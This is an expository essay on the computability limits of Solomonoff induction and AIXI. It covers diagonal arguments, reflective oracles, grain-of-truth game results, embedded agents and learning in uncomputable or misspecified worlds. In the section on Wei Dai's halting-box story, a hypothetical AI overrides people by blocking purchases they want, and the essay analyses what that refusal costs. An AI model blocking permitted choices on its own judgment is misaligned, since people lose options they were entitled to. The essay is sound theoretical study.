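Putnam thought that working scientists escape the dilemma. They accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and keep it until the data refute it, and this procedure finds any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Kevin Kelly and colleagues objected in 1994 that the procedure gets its hypotheses from outside. No program can generate a list of exactly the computable hypotheses, so if the proposals cover all of them, the source of the proposals is uncomputable. Carnap's methods would do just as well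 with the same source. Sterkenburg agrees and concludes that either science can't discover some computable patterns or science is itself uncomputable.

### Naming the law

Putnam's argument concerns forecasts, but Mark Gold proved a companion result in the 1960s for learners that try to identify the law that generates the data. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of an unknown computable function f, and after each value it guesses a program that computes f. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program. No computable learner succeeds for every computable f.

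The proof constructs a computable function on which the learner never settles on a program. Suppose the learner has seen some finite string of values and currently names program e. The string could continue with only zeros, or with a 1 and then only zeros. These continuations give two different computable functions, so a successful learner would have to settle on a different program for each. At least one of those programs is not e, so some finite continuation makes the learner name another program, and a search will find one. Adding that continuation to the string and repeating the process indefinitely produces the function.

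A learner without computational limits could list all the programs that give a value for every input, then apply the general procedure for questions that are solvable in the limit to that list. A computable learner can't make the list, because it can't tell a program that will never give a value from one that is slow.

Computer scientists use oracles to measure how much help the learner would need. An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. In 1991, Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum determined exactly which oracles suffice. Logicians call these oracles "high", and Donald Martin proved that they are the ones that make it possible to compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function.

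The learner can use such a function, g, to decide how long to wait for a program's output. It goes through claims of the form "program e is correct, and from the k-th value on it computes the n-th value within g(n) steps". It can refute any false claim by finding a wrong value or a computation that exceeds g(n) steps. A correct program's running time is itself a computable function, so g eventually exceeds it, and some claim about that program is true. The learner always names the program in the first claim it has not refuted, so it eventually settles on a correct program. An oracle for the halting problem is high, and so are some strictly weaker oracles.

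### How the universal mixture escapes

Solomonoff's predictor M satisfies Putnam's first condition, so it must violate the second. Leike and Hutter derive this directly in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). If M were computable, Putnam's construction would yield a computable sequence on which M gives each bit a probability of at most one half. The first t bits would then have a probability of at most 2^(−t) under M. But the program for this sequence would have some positive weight w in the mixture, so by dominance that probability could never fall below w. If w were 2^(−300), the two bounds would contradict each other at the 301st bit.

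The mixture becomes uncomputable because its class includes processes that may hang. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents including them as a deliberate way around diagonal arguments and compares it with a standard move in the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list every computable function that is defined for all inputs, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined for all n, yet it would differ from every function on the list, so no such program exists. If the list may also include functions that are undefined for some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because the new function is on the list at some position k and f_k(k) is undefined. Semimeasures avoid the contradiction for probabilities in the same way, which is why their class can contain its own mixture.

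### Sterkenburg's case against a universal method

M could be called universal because it learns the truth in every possible world, but only if every possible world is computable. Sterkenburg finds a second reading more promising. Whatever nature is like, the methods people can use plausibly have to be computable, and on every data stream M loses at most a constant more than any computable forecaster. M would then succeed whenever any method does, which is how Hans Reichenbach had hoped to justify induction.

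M is not one of the methods people can use. The defender can reply by counting as a method anything derived from a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which includes M. But a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and although a program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, its estimate of the ratio may go up and down along the way.

Sterkenburg uses Putnam's original argument to show that no program can approach M's forecasts from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing ones until the program shows that M gives another 1 a probability above one half, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. Each run of ones must end, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable, and M learns every computable sequence. The sequence we built is also computable, but M gives the wrong bit a probability above one half before every 0. M therefore never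 learns it, which is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

M's forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. If the defender counts every limit-computable forecaster as a method, Putnam's construction, given an oracle for the halting problem, shows that each of them fails on some limit-computable sequence. The same argument works at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The thesis's discussion of universality concludes that Putnam was right.

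The 2026 chapter adds that, in practice, anyone who forecasts with M has to stop the calculation at some point and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can make that decision, the procedure is not mechanical.

These arguments don't affect the loss bound, but they refute the claim that M is the best of all methods someone could follow. Sterkenburg also points out that a mixture over just the computable laws, without semimeasures, is enough if one only wants convergence to the truth.

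### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, adapt the diagonal argument to an agent. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. A second program can then serve as an environment that simulates this policy, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first departure on. AIXI never departs, so it receives no reward, and by on-policy convergence the value it expects approaches zero. But the environment started with some positive weight w in the mixture. Every percept has matched what this environment predicts with certainty, so its weight never falls below w, and departing has an expected value of at least w. Once the expected value of staying falls below w, AIXI would have to depart from its own policy. This is a contradiction, so no program computes AIXI.

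Leike and Hutter locate AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, where the limit-computable functions form level Δ2. Two things can push the agent above that level. The first is a tie between actions with exactly the same value. As the estimates of those values improve, they may keep switching which action is ahead forever, so the choice never settles.

The second is a quirk in Hutter's original definition of value, which counts only the rewards in futures that never end. This matters because some hypotheses in the mixture are processes that may stop. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction. The other gives almost no reward, and the interaction then continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent prefers the second action. Counting every reward received corrects this and makes the agent easier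 to compute.

| Agent with an unlimited, discounted future | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | Δ3 | Δ2 (limit-computable) |
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable law that never hangs | Δ2 (limit-computable) | Δ1 (computable) |

The levels are upper bounds. For the original definition, Leike and Hutter also prove that on some reference machines, no policy within a certain fixed ε of the optimum is limit-computable. For the corrected definition, they prove a weaker lower bound, that on some machines the policy is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem.

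Tolerating a small loss removes the problem of ties. For example, a program can keep its current choice of action until another looks better by a certain margin. As the estimates improve, the switching stops. If the margins shrink quickly enough from one time step to the next, the total loss never exceeds ε.

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because there is then an anytime algorithm for it. Such an algorithm can be stopped at any moment, and its current answer is close to the right one if it has run for long enough. But no program can calculate how long is enough. If one could, we could always run the algorithm until its forecast was within 0.1 of M's, which would give us a computable predictor. On the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against that predictor, M would give each bit a probability of at most 0.6. M's probability for the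 whole string would then shrink toward zero as the string grew, which would contradict dominance.

An approximation can therefore be made arbitrarily accurate on any particular history, but no computable schedule of running times makes it accurate on all of them. For any program meant to approximate AIXI, there is also an environment like the one in the proof that rewards only actions different from those the program would take. The program gets no reward there, whereas AIXI, by the same reasoning about w, would eventually choose a different action and then receive a reward of 1 at every step. The environment's code is only slightly longer than the program's, but the environment has to run the program, so it is a realistic threat only where something has the resources and a reason to simulate the agent, as other agents sometimes do.

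### Games and the grain of truth

None of exact AIXI's hypotheses contains such an opponent or another AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game, each is misspecified, meaning the true law is not among its hypotheses, so the convergence theorems don't apply to either.

Game theorists already knew a general form of this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analyzed infinitely repeated games in which players start with priors over one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always choose a best reply. They proved that the players learn to predict each other and that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain appreciably by changing strategy alone. The theorem assumes that each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do.

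A small class of strategies can easily be chosen to contain the best replies to beliefs about its own members. Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, and defects permanently once the other player has defected. The best reply to any belief about such an opponent is to cooperate until some round and then defect, or to cooperate forever, so it is also in the class.

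*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why larger classes cause trouble. Suppose the first player's best policy lies outside the class that the second player considers. Adding it to that class changes the second player's beliefs and therefore its best policy. The new policy may lie outside the first player's class, and adding it there changes the first player's best policy. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members. The class of computable strategies is not a fixed point, because the best reply to a mixture of all of them need not be computable. Several impossibility results followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper, and for two decades only small classes were known to work.

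### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 by introducing reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above q?", where the program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

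A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always had to give a definite, correct answer could not exist, because the program would make either answer false. A reflective oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

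The same device blocks Putnam's construction. Suppose a predictor mixes all the programs that use the oracle, and one of these programs uses it to find which next bit the predictor rates more probable, then outputs the opposite bit. Once the predictor gives this program more than half of its weight, its forecast must be exactly one half. If it leaned toward 1, the program would output 0 with certainty, and the predictor would have to lean toward 0 instead; a lean toward 0 leads to the same contradiction. The program's output is then a series of fair coin tosses, for which one half is the right forecast.

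Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies with a grain of truth, and showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the earlier work had not correctly formulated and proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. Their class contains every computable strategy and best replies to every reasonable prior over the class.

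Bayesian players with such priors approach a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game. If the game is unknown, players who use Thompson sampling come to play approximate Nash equilibria in any computable multi-agent environment. These players draw a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and act for a while as if it were true. All the constructions are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the reflective-oracle version of AIXI is in one respect easier to compute than the original. It has an anytime algorithm that uses random numbers, and nobody has shown the same for the original without allowing a loss of ε.

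With this solution, the players no longer need to be more powerful than everything they meet, but they must all rely on the same oracle, which selects one of the many consistent sets of mutual beliefs for them. They still cannot learn every world, because the predictor is limit-computable and Putnam's construction with a halting oracle produces a sequence that defeats it. Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that the agents still have unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how they would treat a chance to improve themselves.

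### Agents that predict their own actions

In ordinary AIXI, actions are inputs that the hypotheses do not explain. An agent that is part of the world should perhaps treat its actions like any other event. The most direct way to do this is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, including actions, and plan with the resulting probabilities for percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and note that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

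The agent now treats its own actions as evidence about its environment, because hypotheses that predicted an action gain weight when the agent takes it. But the procedure that chooses those actions is still harder to compute than any of the agent's hypotheses, so the convergence theorems don't cover the history it produces. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

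Joint AIXI's mixture can then fail in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the bit the agent just sent. For some sequence of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct percept keeps falling short of one by more than a fixed amount, so its probability for the whole series of percepts goes to zero. AIXI's usual mixture gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so it learns the environment whatever the agent does.

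The second result is more favorable. Solomonoff proposed dividing a semimeasure's forecasts by their sum, so that they add up to one. With this correction, the joint mixture learns every deterministic environment in the class, even against adversarial actions. Together the two theorems show that the uncorrected mixture fails in the copying environment because it keeps giving some probability to the stream ending, not because it starts predicting the wrong bit. The division removes exactly this probability. Whether the correction also works for environments that involve chance is an open question. No adversary controls a real agent, so it is also open whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions itself.

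Meulemans and colleagues at Google go further and treat each hypothesis as a universe that includes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. To give such agents a grain of truth, they construct a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can consistently consider universes in which other agents use the same predictor. They prove that one exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

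These agents can cooperate where ordinary ones would not. Suppose two copies of an agent play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that knows it is facing a copy, and treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do, expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, because defecting gets it 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues favor treating the choice as evidence.

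They also argue that a preference for simple universes leads to such reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, the description of a universe with two copies of the agent has to include that program only once, whereas two unrelated agents of the same size take about 2,000 bits. An agent with Solomonoff's weights therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it, so its willingness to cooperate depends on the assumption that simple worlds are more likely.

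### The anvil problem

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Critics have concluded that a machine built on this model would not recognize that it depends on its hardware, and might drop an anvil on its computer to find out what happens. This claim can only concern approximations of AIXI, because exact AIXI does not run on hardware. Wyeth replies that nobody has shown that approximations would behave this way.

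The definitions alone don't settle the dispute. A computable environment can stop giving rewards forever after a certain action, so the mixture includes the hypothesis that a falling anvil leads to zero reward. An agent that has lost reward through smaller accidents, such as a broken camera, could come to favor this hypothesis. But the agent can't test it and survive, and hypotheses in which the rewards continue fit the same history. The agent's behavior then depends on which kind of hypothesis generalizes more simply from the accidents it has seen.

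Damage to the agent's reasoning is harder for it to foresee than damage to its sensors. When AIXI evaluates a plan, it assumes that it will choose all its later actions by the same maximization. It would therefore expect no harm from a blow that corrupted this calculation but left its sensors and motors intact. An agent that is uncertain about its own policy can at least represent the danger. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is such an agent. It predicts its later actions and optimizes only the next one. None of the theorems about these agents shows whether they would give the danger enough weight before their first serious accident.

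## Worlds that no program generates

A world that contains another AIXI is only one of the worlds AIXI leaves out. The universal mixture gives weight to every law that a program can compute and to no others. Whether this omission is serious depends on what the other laws are like, whether an agent could discover that it lives under one, and how much worse it would do by assuming that the law is computable.

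The assumption allows for chance but rules out laws whose probabilities no program can calculate. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, describe a computable process as a computer combined with a source of randomness, such as a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program outputs the same endless series of tosses as the coin, but the law behind the tosses, one half for each side every time, is trivial to compute. An example of a law that the assumption rules out is a lamp lighting up on day n if and only if the nth computer program eventually halts. This law is deterministic and fits into one sentence, but no program can compute it.

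Vitányi and Chater defend the assumption partly by pointing to some theorists' view that all physical processes are computable. They add that most cognitive scientists think the brain can represent only computable processes, in which case it could not learn any others, and that all existing models of learning run on computers. Sterkenburg considers the claim about physical processes hard to evaluate and cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the statistician's computational limits.

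### Whether the agent could find out

No finite record can contradict the assumption that the world follows a computable law. The law of a fair coin is computable and gives every finite string of bits a positive probability, so some computable law allows whatever the agent has seen. If we leave chance aside, a sharper question is whether a learner can settle in the limit that its data stream is computable, meaning that a single program prints all of it.

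An ideal method can verify in the limit that a data stream is computable. It uses a list of all computable streams, which exists even though no program can produce it. The method answers "false" whenever a new bit rules out the first stream on the list that had matched the data so far, and "true" otherwise. If the data stream is computable, the method eventually settles on "true". If it is uncomputable, every stream on the list eventually fails to match, so the method answers "false" infinitely often.

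No computable method can do the same. Suppose a program could. Any finite string has uncomputable continuations, and on each of them the program must at some later point answer something other than "true", or it would settle on "true" for an uncomputable stream. Every finite string therefore has a finite extension that makes the program answer something other than "true", and a search will find one. If we start with the empty string and repeatedly extend it this way, we produce a computable stream. The program answers something other than "true" infinitely often on this stream, so it fails to verify that the stream is computable.

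To refute the claim in the limit, a method would have to settle on "false" exactly when the stream is uncomputable. No method of any kind can do this. Take a method that never settles on "false" for a computable stream. We can build an uncomputable stream on which it doesn't settle on "false" either:

1. Add a bit that differs from the bit at the same place in the first stream on the list of computable streams.
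2. Add zeros until the method answers something other than "false". This must happen, because the string so far, followed by zeros forever, is computable.
3. Repeat both steps with the second stream on the list, then the third, and so on.

The result differs from every computable stream, yet the method keeps departing from "false".

An agent in an uncomputable world can therefore repeatedly suspect that its world is uncomputable, but no reliable method lets it settle on that conclusion. Its record of losses doesn't settle the question either. M's total log loss on a stream is finite if and only if the stream is computable, but no finite part of the record shows whether the total will grow without bound.

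### Three streams of a million bits

The false assumption does much more harm on some uncomputable streams than on others. The halting sequence is one uncomputable stream. Its nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can reconstruct the first million bits by running those programs in parallel until that many have halted, then writing 1 for the ones that halted and 0 for the rest.

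The length of the string and the number of ones take at most 20 bits each, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. So a program of about 40 bits, plus a constant for the instructions and a few bits to mark where the numbers end, prints the whole string. By dominance, M's total log loss is at most about 40 bits plus a constant, while a forecaster who always answers "one half" loses a million bits. Hutter similarly shows that the probabilities M gives to the wrong bits add up to at most the length of such a program times ln 2, which here is about 28 plus a constant.

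None of M's hypotheses describes the whole halting sequence, but M predicts it well by relying on an endless succession of them. The program that prints the first million bits is useless after that, and M must then rely on a program with larger numbers in it. Each doubling of the sequence's length adds about two bits to the bound on total loss, so the loss can grow forever, but ever more slowly.

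The binary digits of the halting probability Ω are much harder to predict. Ω is the chance that the reference machine halts if coin tosses supply its program. This definition fixes every digit, but the digits pass every computable test for randomness, and no program much shorter than a million bits prints the first million. M loses a million bits on these, to within a constant. A forecaster with an oracle for the halting problem could calculate every digit and lose nothing. But any computable forecaster also loses about a million bits, so M does no worse than computable forecasters do.

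An opponent able to calculate M's forecasts can use Putnam's construction to build a still more hostile stream, on which the bit M considers more likely is always wrong and M loses at least one bit at every step. But if the law of a fair coin takes c bits to write down, M can lose at most c bits more than a forecaster who always answers "one half". Over a million steps, its total loss is therefore between a million bits and a million plus c. Each time M gives the true bit a probability of 1/4 or less, it loses at least one bit more than the minimum, so this can happen at most c times and M is almost never confidently wrong.

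M does worse against its rivals if the learner has to name the next bit instead of stating a probability. A learner that always names the bit M rates more likely makes a million mistakes on this stream. One program that always guesses 0 and another that always guesses 1 would make a million mistakes between them, so at least one of them makes no more than half a million.

### Judging the mixture against other programs

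On any stream, including these three, M's log loss exceeds that of any given computable forecaster by at most a constant. If we follow Sterkenburg and read computability as a limit on the forecasters M is compared with, the world need not be computable.

Hutter applies this idea to a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule of succession is computable, and over n tosses it loses about ½ log₂ n bits more than a forecaster who knows the bias. For a million tosses this is about 10 bits, so M's excess loss is at most about 10 bits plus a constant. In general, if some computable predictor's expected excess loss grows more slowly than the number of observations, M's does too.

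The bound limits the total loss but does not guarantee convergence. Sterkenburg notes that M cannot be expected to converge to the correct forecasts on every stream where some competitor does.

A competitor may also know only part of a pattern. Suppose that every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) observe in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon predict the even bits. The constant bound doesn't cover this case, because a rule for the even bits alone doesn't forecast the whole stream, and the odd bits may follow no computable law. Lattimore and colleagues proved that M's forecasts for the even bits can fail to converge to certainty. Normalizing the forecasts so that they add up to one makes them converge.

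Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied how fast this happens. Even with normalized forecasts, the errors on the repeated bits can add up to infinity, although they shrink toward zero. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but for a pattern with a program of k bits, the proven bound contains the factor 4^k, which is about 10^60 for k = 100. Whether a much better bound exists is an open question. The prospects are better if the learner labels a series of arbitrary inputs by a fixed rule, such as whether a film is in color. If the rule runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the sum of the squared errors grows only slightly faster than the cube of k.

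Infinite sums of errors affect forecasts about the distant future. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a forecaster who sees the sun rise every day and also sees the output of a black box with no known connection to the sun. For some outputs, which they call fearful sequences, the forecaster's probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow shrinks toward zero, but so slowly that the daily probabilities add up to infinity. Given a fearful sequence, the forecaster is certain that the sun will fail to rise one day. Each fearful sequence is uncomputable, and the set of them has probability zero under every computable law. The problem might matter to an agent planning for the distant future, though someone predicting only tomorrow's sunrise would hardly notice it.

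*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) avoids the infinite sums by changing the class of hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can use the forecasts of the predictor that contains it. The class therefore includes a hypothesis that follows a partial rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. This hypothesis and the predictor differ only on the bits that the rule covers, so by dominance the predictor's extra loss on those bits never exceeds a constant, whatever generates the other bits. The argument doesn't work for M, because M's forecasts are only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that copies them may fall outside M's class.

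### A box that solves the halting problem

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) tells a story in which human beliefs diverge from the universal mixture. Aliens offer to sell black boxes that can tell whether any given program halts, at a rate of one question per hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no mistake, and many people want to buy a box. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud has a prior that covers only computable worlds, so it gives such boxes probability zero, attributes the sample's record to luck and blocks the sales. Dai concludes that the formal theory fails to capture the ordinary notion of induction, because some evidence could convince people that uncomputable phenomena exist.

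The story is partly unfair to exact Solomonoff induction, because a learner can give zero weight to a box that is always right without attributing every right answer to luck. If the scientists go through the programs in numerical order, the box's answers are the halting sequence, and M loses only about 40 bits plus a constant on the first million answers, which would take 114 years to collect. The hypothesis that the box guesses at random loses one bit on every answer, so M soon gives it very little weight. M would predict the answers better than the scientists, who may trust the box completely but can't calculate what it will answer. However, M can't represent the general belief that the box is right about every program, because its hypotheses can match any finite number of the answers but never all of them.

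A comment in the LessWrong discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* replaces the box with a sheet of paper that supposedly shows the first thousand digits of Ω. According to the comment, Solomonoff induction gives the next digit only an even chance of being correct, however many digits people have verified. This would be true if M had to predict the digits before seeing the sheet. But once M has seen the sheet, a short program can predict that each verified digit will match the one on the sheet, so M's total loss on the verified digits is at most a constant.

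*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later list by Dai, raises the practical question of whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent people might build, even without correct beliefs. For prediction with the exact mixture M, the constant bound suggests the answer is yes, since any rival people could build would presumably be a program. An approximation of M has no such guarantee against all programs, because it is itself a program, and a diagonal construction can produce a computable sequence that it predicts badly.

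Dai also explains why a more powerful prior would not remove the gap in M's beliefs. A prior based on computers with a halting oracle gives probability zero to devices that solve the halting problem for those computers. Dai once proposed measuring simplicity by the length of a description in set theory instead, but this prior excludes a device that decides the truth of every set-theoretic statement. In the discussion of *Open Problems*, one reader suggested assuming that all relevant physics is computable. Another suggested redefining "computable" to include whatever such a device can do, but each redefinition would admit only one new device, and Dai's argument would apply to the next.

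### When choices change the data

The constant bound compares two forecasters on the same stream, where neither can change the next bit by predicting it. An agent's actions do change what comes next, so a competitor that had chosen differently would by now have a different history, and the bound doesn't compare losses across histories.

Suppose a box costs 100 and earns its owner 1 for each of a thousand correct answers. If the box works, a buyer ends up 900 ahead. If Dai's AI had merely watched someone else use the box, its initial disbelief would have added a limited number of bits to its prediction loss, and it would have learned to expect the earnings. By blocking the sale, it forgoes the 900 and the evidence that could have changed its mind. Its forecasts for a world without boxes may be excellent. The constant bound on its extra prediction loss holds for the history it actually sees,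 but doesn't limit how much money it forgoes.

A better agent could not restore the guarantee for rewards, because no single agent can keep up with all programs at once, as a single forecaster can. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never return. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the right door to nothing. In another, the rewards are swapped. "Go left" and "go right" are both very short programs. Whichever door the agent chooses, in one of the two worlds it earns 1 less at every step than one of these programs, so its total shortfall grows without limit if rewards are not discounted. Choosing by coin toss only halves the expected shortfall.

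AIXI also loses a guarantee in uncomputable worlds. In computable worlds, it comes to predict its own rewards correctly, which is called on-policy convergence. This result depends on AIXI giving the true environment positive weight. If that weight is zero, AIXI can still predict its percepts about as well as any computable model would on the same history, but its expected reward need not approach the true expected reward.

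### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

The people in Dai's story believe a theory whose predictions they can't calculate. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, prove that a computer can test some theories of this kind. Their result contradicts a simple picture of science that goes back to Karl Popper, in which scientists can test a theory only by deriving predictions and comparing them with the data.

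An improved version of Dai's box illustrates how. For each program in turn, it prints either "never" or the exact number of steps after which the program halts. A computer can expose any mistake by running the program. It detects a wrong number after that many steps, and a wrong "never" when the program halts. A computable method can therefore refute with certainty the theory that the box is always right, although no program can compute what the box will print. This was impossible with the original box, because if it wrongly answered that a program halts, the computer would wait forever and could never rule out that the program would still halt.

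Kelly and Schulte extend the idea to all of arithmetic. A simplified version of their theory predicts a stream that contains the correct verdict on every arithmetical statement. When a true statement asserts that a number with some property exists, the stream also contains the smallest such number. Logicians have known since the work of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays that a few conditions determine all the verdicts. The verdicts on the simplest statements must match the results of computation. The statement that some number has property P must be true exactly when at least one of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on is true.

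The examples in the stream make these conditions testable. If the stream gives 17 as the smallest number with property P, the method looks up the verdicts on P(0) to P(17). If the stream marks as false the statement that some number has the property, a single P(n) marked as true exposes the error. A stream that passes every test must be right about the simplest statements, therefore about those one level up, and so on. A computable method can thus refute the theory with certainty if it is false. The theory also predicts every observation, but its predictions are not arithmetically definable, so they lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. No computer could derive them all, even with an oracle for the halting problem, for the halting problem of computers with that oracle, or for any finite number of steps further up.

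The method succeeds because it can wait for more data. The data may not reveal whether P(17) holds until long after the claim that depends on it has appeared, so they can contradict the theory well before the contradiction is detected. More computing time would not remove this delay because, as Kelly and Schulte emphasize, the method may need later observations to show that the earlier ones were already inconsistent with the theory.

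A Bayesian learner must give a theory probability zero as soon as an observation contradicts it. Suppose the learner's probability for the theory also approached 1 if the theory were true and 0 if it were false. We could then find, say, the theory's 500th prediction by searching through all finite series of at least 500 observations for one after which the learner still gives the theory a positive probability. Such a series exists because the probability approaches 1 on the predicted stream. The series must agree with the theory, or the probability would be zero, so its 500th entry is the prediction we want.

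No arithmetically definable Bayesian can gradually decide the theory. If one could, the predictions would be no harder to define than the learner's own probabilities, but the predictions are not arithmetically definable. This applies to every learner that updates on M or on AIXI's mixture, and to any Bayesian that uses one of the stronger oracles just described.

A defender of Bayesian learning can reply that every Bayesian learner still succeeds with probability 1 according to its own prior. If the prior gives the theory probability zero, the learner fails only on the one stream that the theory predicts. Kelly and Schulte acknowledge this and leave the reader to decide whether a learner should have to succeed on every stream or only with probability 1. They add that a computable method does succeed on every stream here. This weakens the usual excuse that no learner could do better on the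 excluded streams.

The theorem requires infinitely many possible observations at each step, just as the improved box must be able to print any number. If the observations are bits instead, and a theory predicts every bit, and a computable method can refute that theory with certainty, then a program can derive the 500th bit. It runs the method on all strings of 500 bits, then on all strings of 501 bits, and so on. At some length, the method has rejected every string with the wrong 500th bit. Otherwise ever longer strings with the wrong bit would survive, and since each string has only two possible continuations, some infinite stream with the wrong bit would survive forever. With infinitely many possible observations, there are infinitely many strings of each length, so the program could never check them all.

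If the improved box had to print its numbers one binary digit at a time, a faulty box could print digits forever, and a computer could never show that the number would not end. For bits, Kelly and Schulte prove the weaker result that some theory with predictions beyond the arithmetical hierarchy is computably refutable in the limit. Their argument against Bayesian learners applies to that theory too. They built these theories for the proofs, and they leave open whether any hypothesis of scientific interest has the same properties.

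## How a Bayesian agent behaves when every hypothesis it holds is false

Bayes' rule only moves weight among the hypotheses a learner started with. If the learner is misspecified, the true law is not among them, but the weights still add up to one after every observation, so all the weight stays on false hypotheses. Statisticians have long studied where the weight goes, because their models are nearly always false too. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this work and points out that more data reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior but generally do not help if the hypotheses themselves are wrong.

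### The closest false hypothesis

The weight goes to the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true law μ and a hypothesis ν about a single observation, the divergence is

D(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) · log₂(μ(x)/ν(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is the expected number of extra bits of log loss that a forecaster incurs by using ν when μ is true. It is zero if the two agree on every outcome, and infinite if ν gives probability zero to something that can happen.

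Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a learner has only two hypotheses, that the probability is 2/3 or that it is 1/3. The first hypothesis gives heads twice the probability that the second does, and tails half. Each head therefore doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, adding one bit to the log odds, and each tail halves them, subtracting one bit. The average gain is 0.2 bits per toss, so after 1,000 tosses the odds are around 2^200 to 1 in favor of 2/3. This average gain equals the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the truth, which are 0.214 bits for 1/3 and 0.014 bits for 2/3.

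The same calculation works for any pair of hypotheses about independent observations. With each observation, the log odds shift on average by the difference between the two divergences, so the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence grow exponentially. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, all the weight concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

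The learner in this example becomes practically certain of something false, though 2/3 is fairly close to 0.6. A learner can also misjudge its own uncertainty. Suppose it estimates an average from measurements with a standard deviation of 2, while all its hypotheses assume a standard deviation of 1. Its estimates approach the true average, but its 95 percent intervals are half as wide as they should be, so they contain the true average only about 67 percent of the time. More measurements do not improve this.

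Closeness in this sense also depends heavily on rare events. A hypothesis about daily rainfall might predict almost perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000 but assign a probability of 2^(−1000) to what happens on the remaining day. It would lose 1,000 bits on that day, or about one bit per day on average, so by this measure it would be no better than a hypothesis that treats every day as a coin toss.

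### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

If the coin is fair and the learner still has only the hypotheses 2/3 and 1/3, both have the same divergence from the truth, 0.085 bits, so neither gains on the other on average. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by one bit with equal chance. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the log odds is √10,000 = 100 bits, so odds on the order of 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, are typical. About one run in three ends with odds at least that high for one of the two hypotheses, and more than nine in ten end with odds of at least 1,000 to 1.

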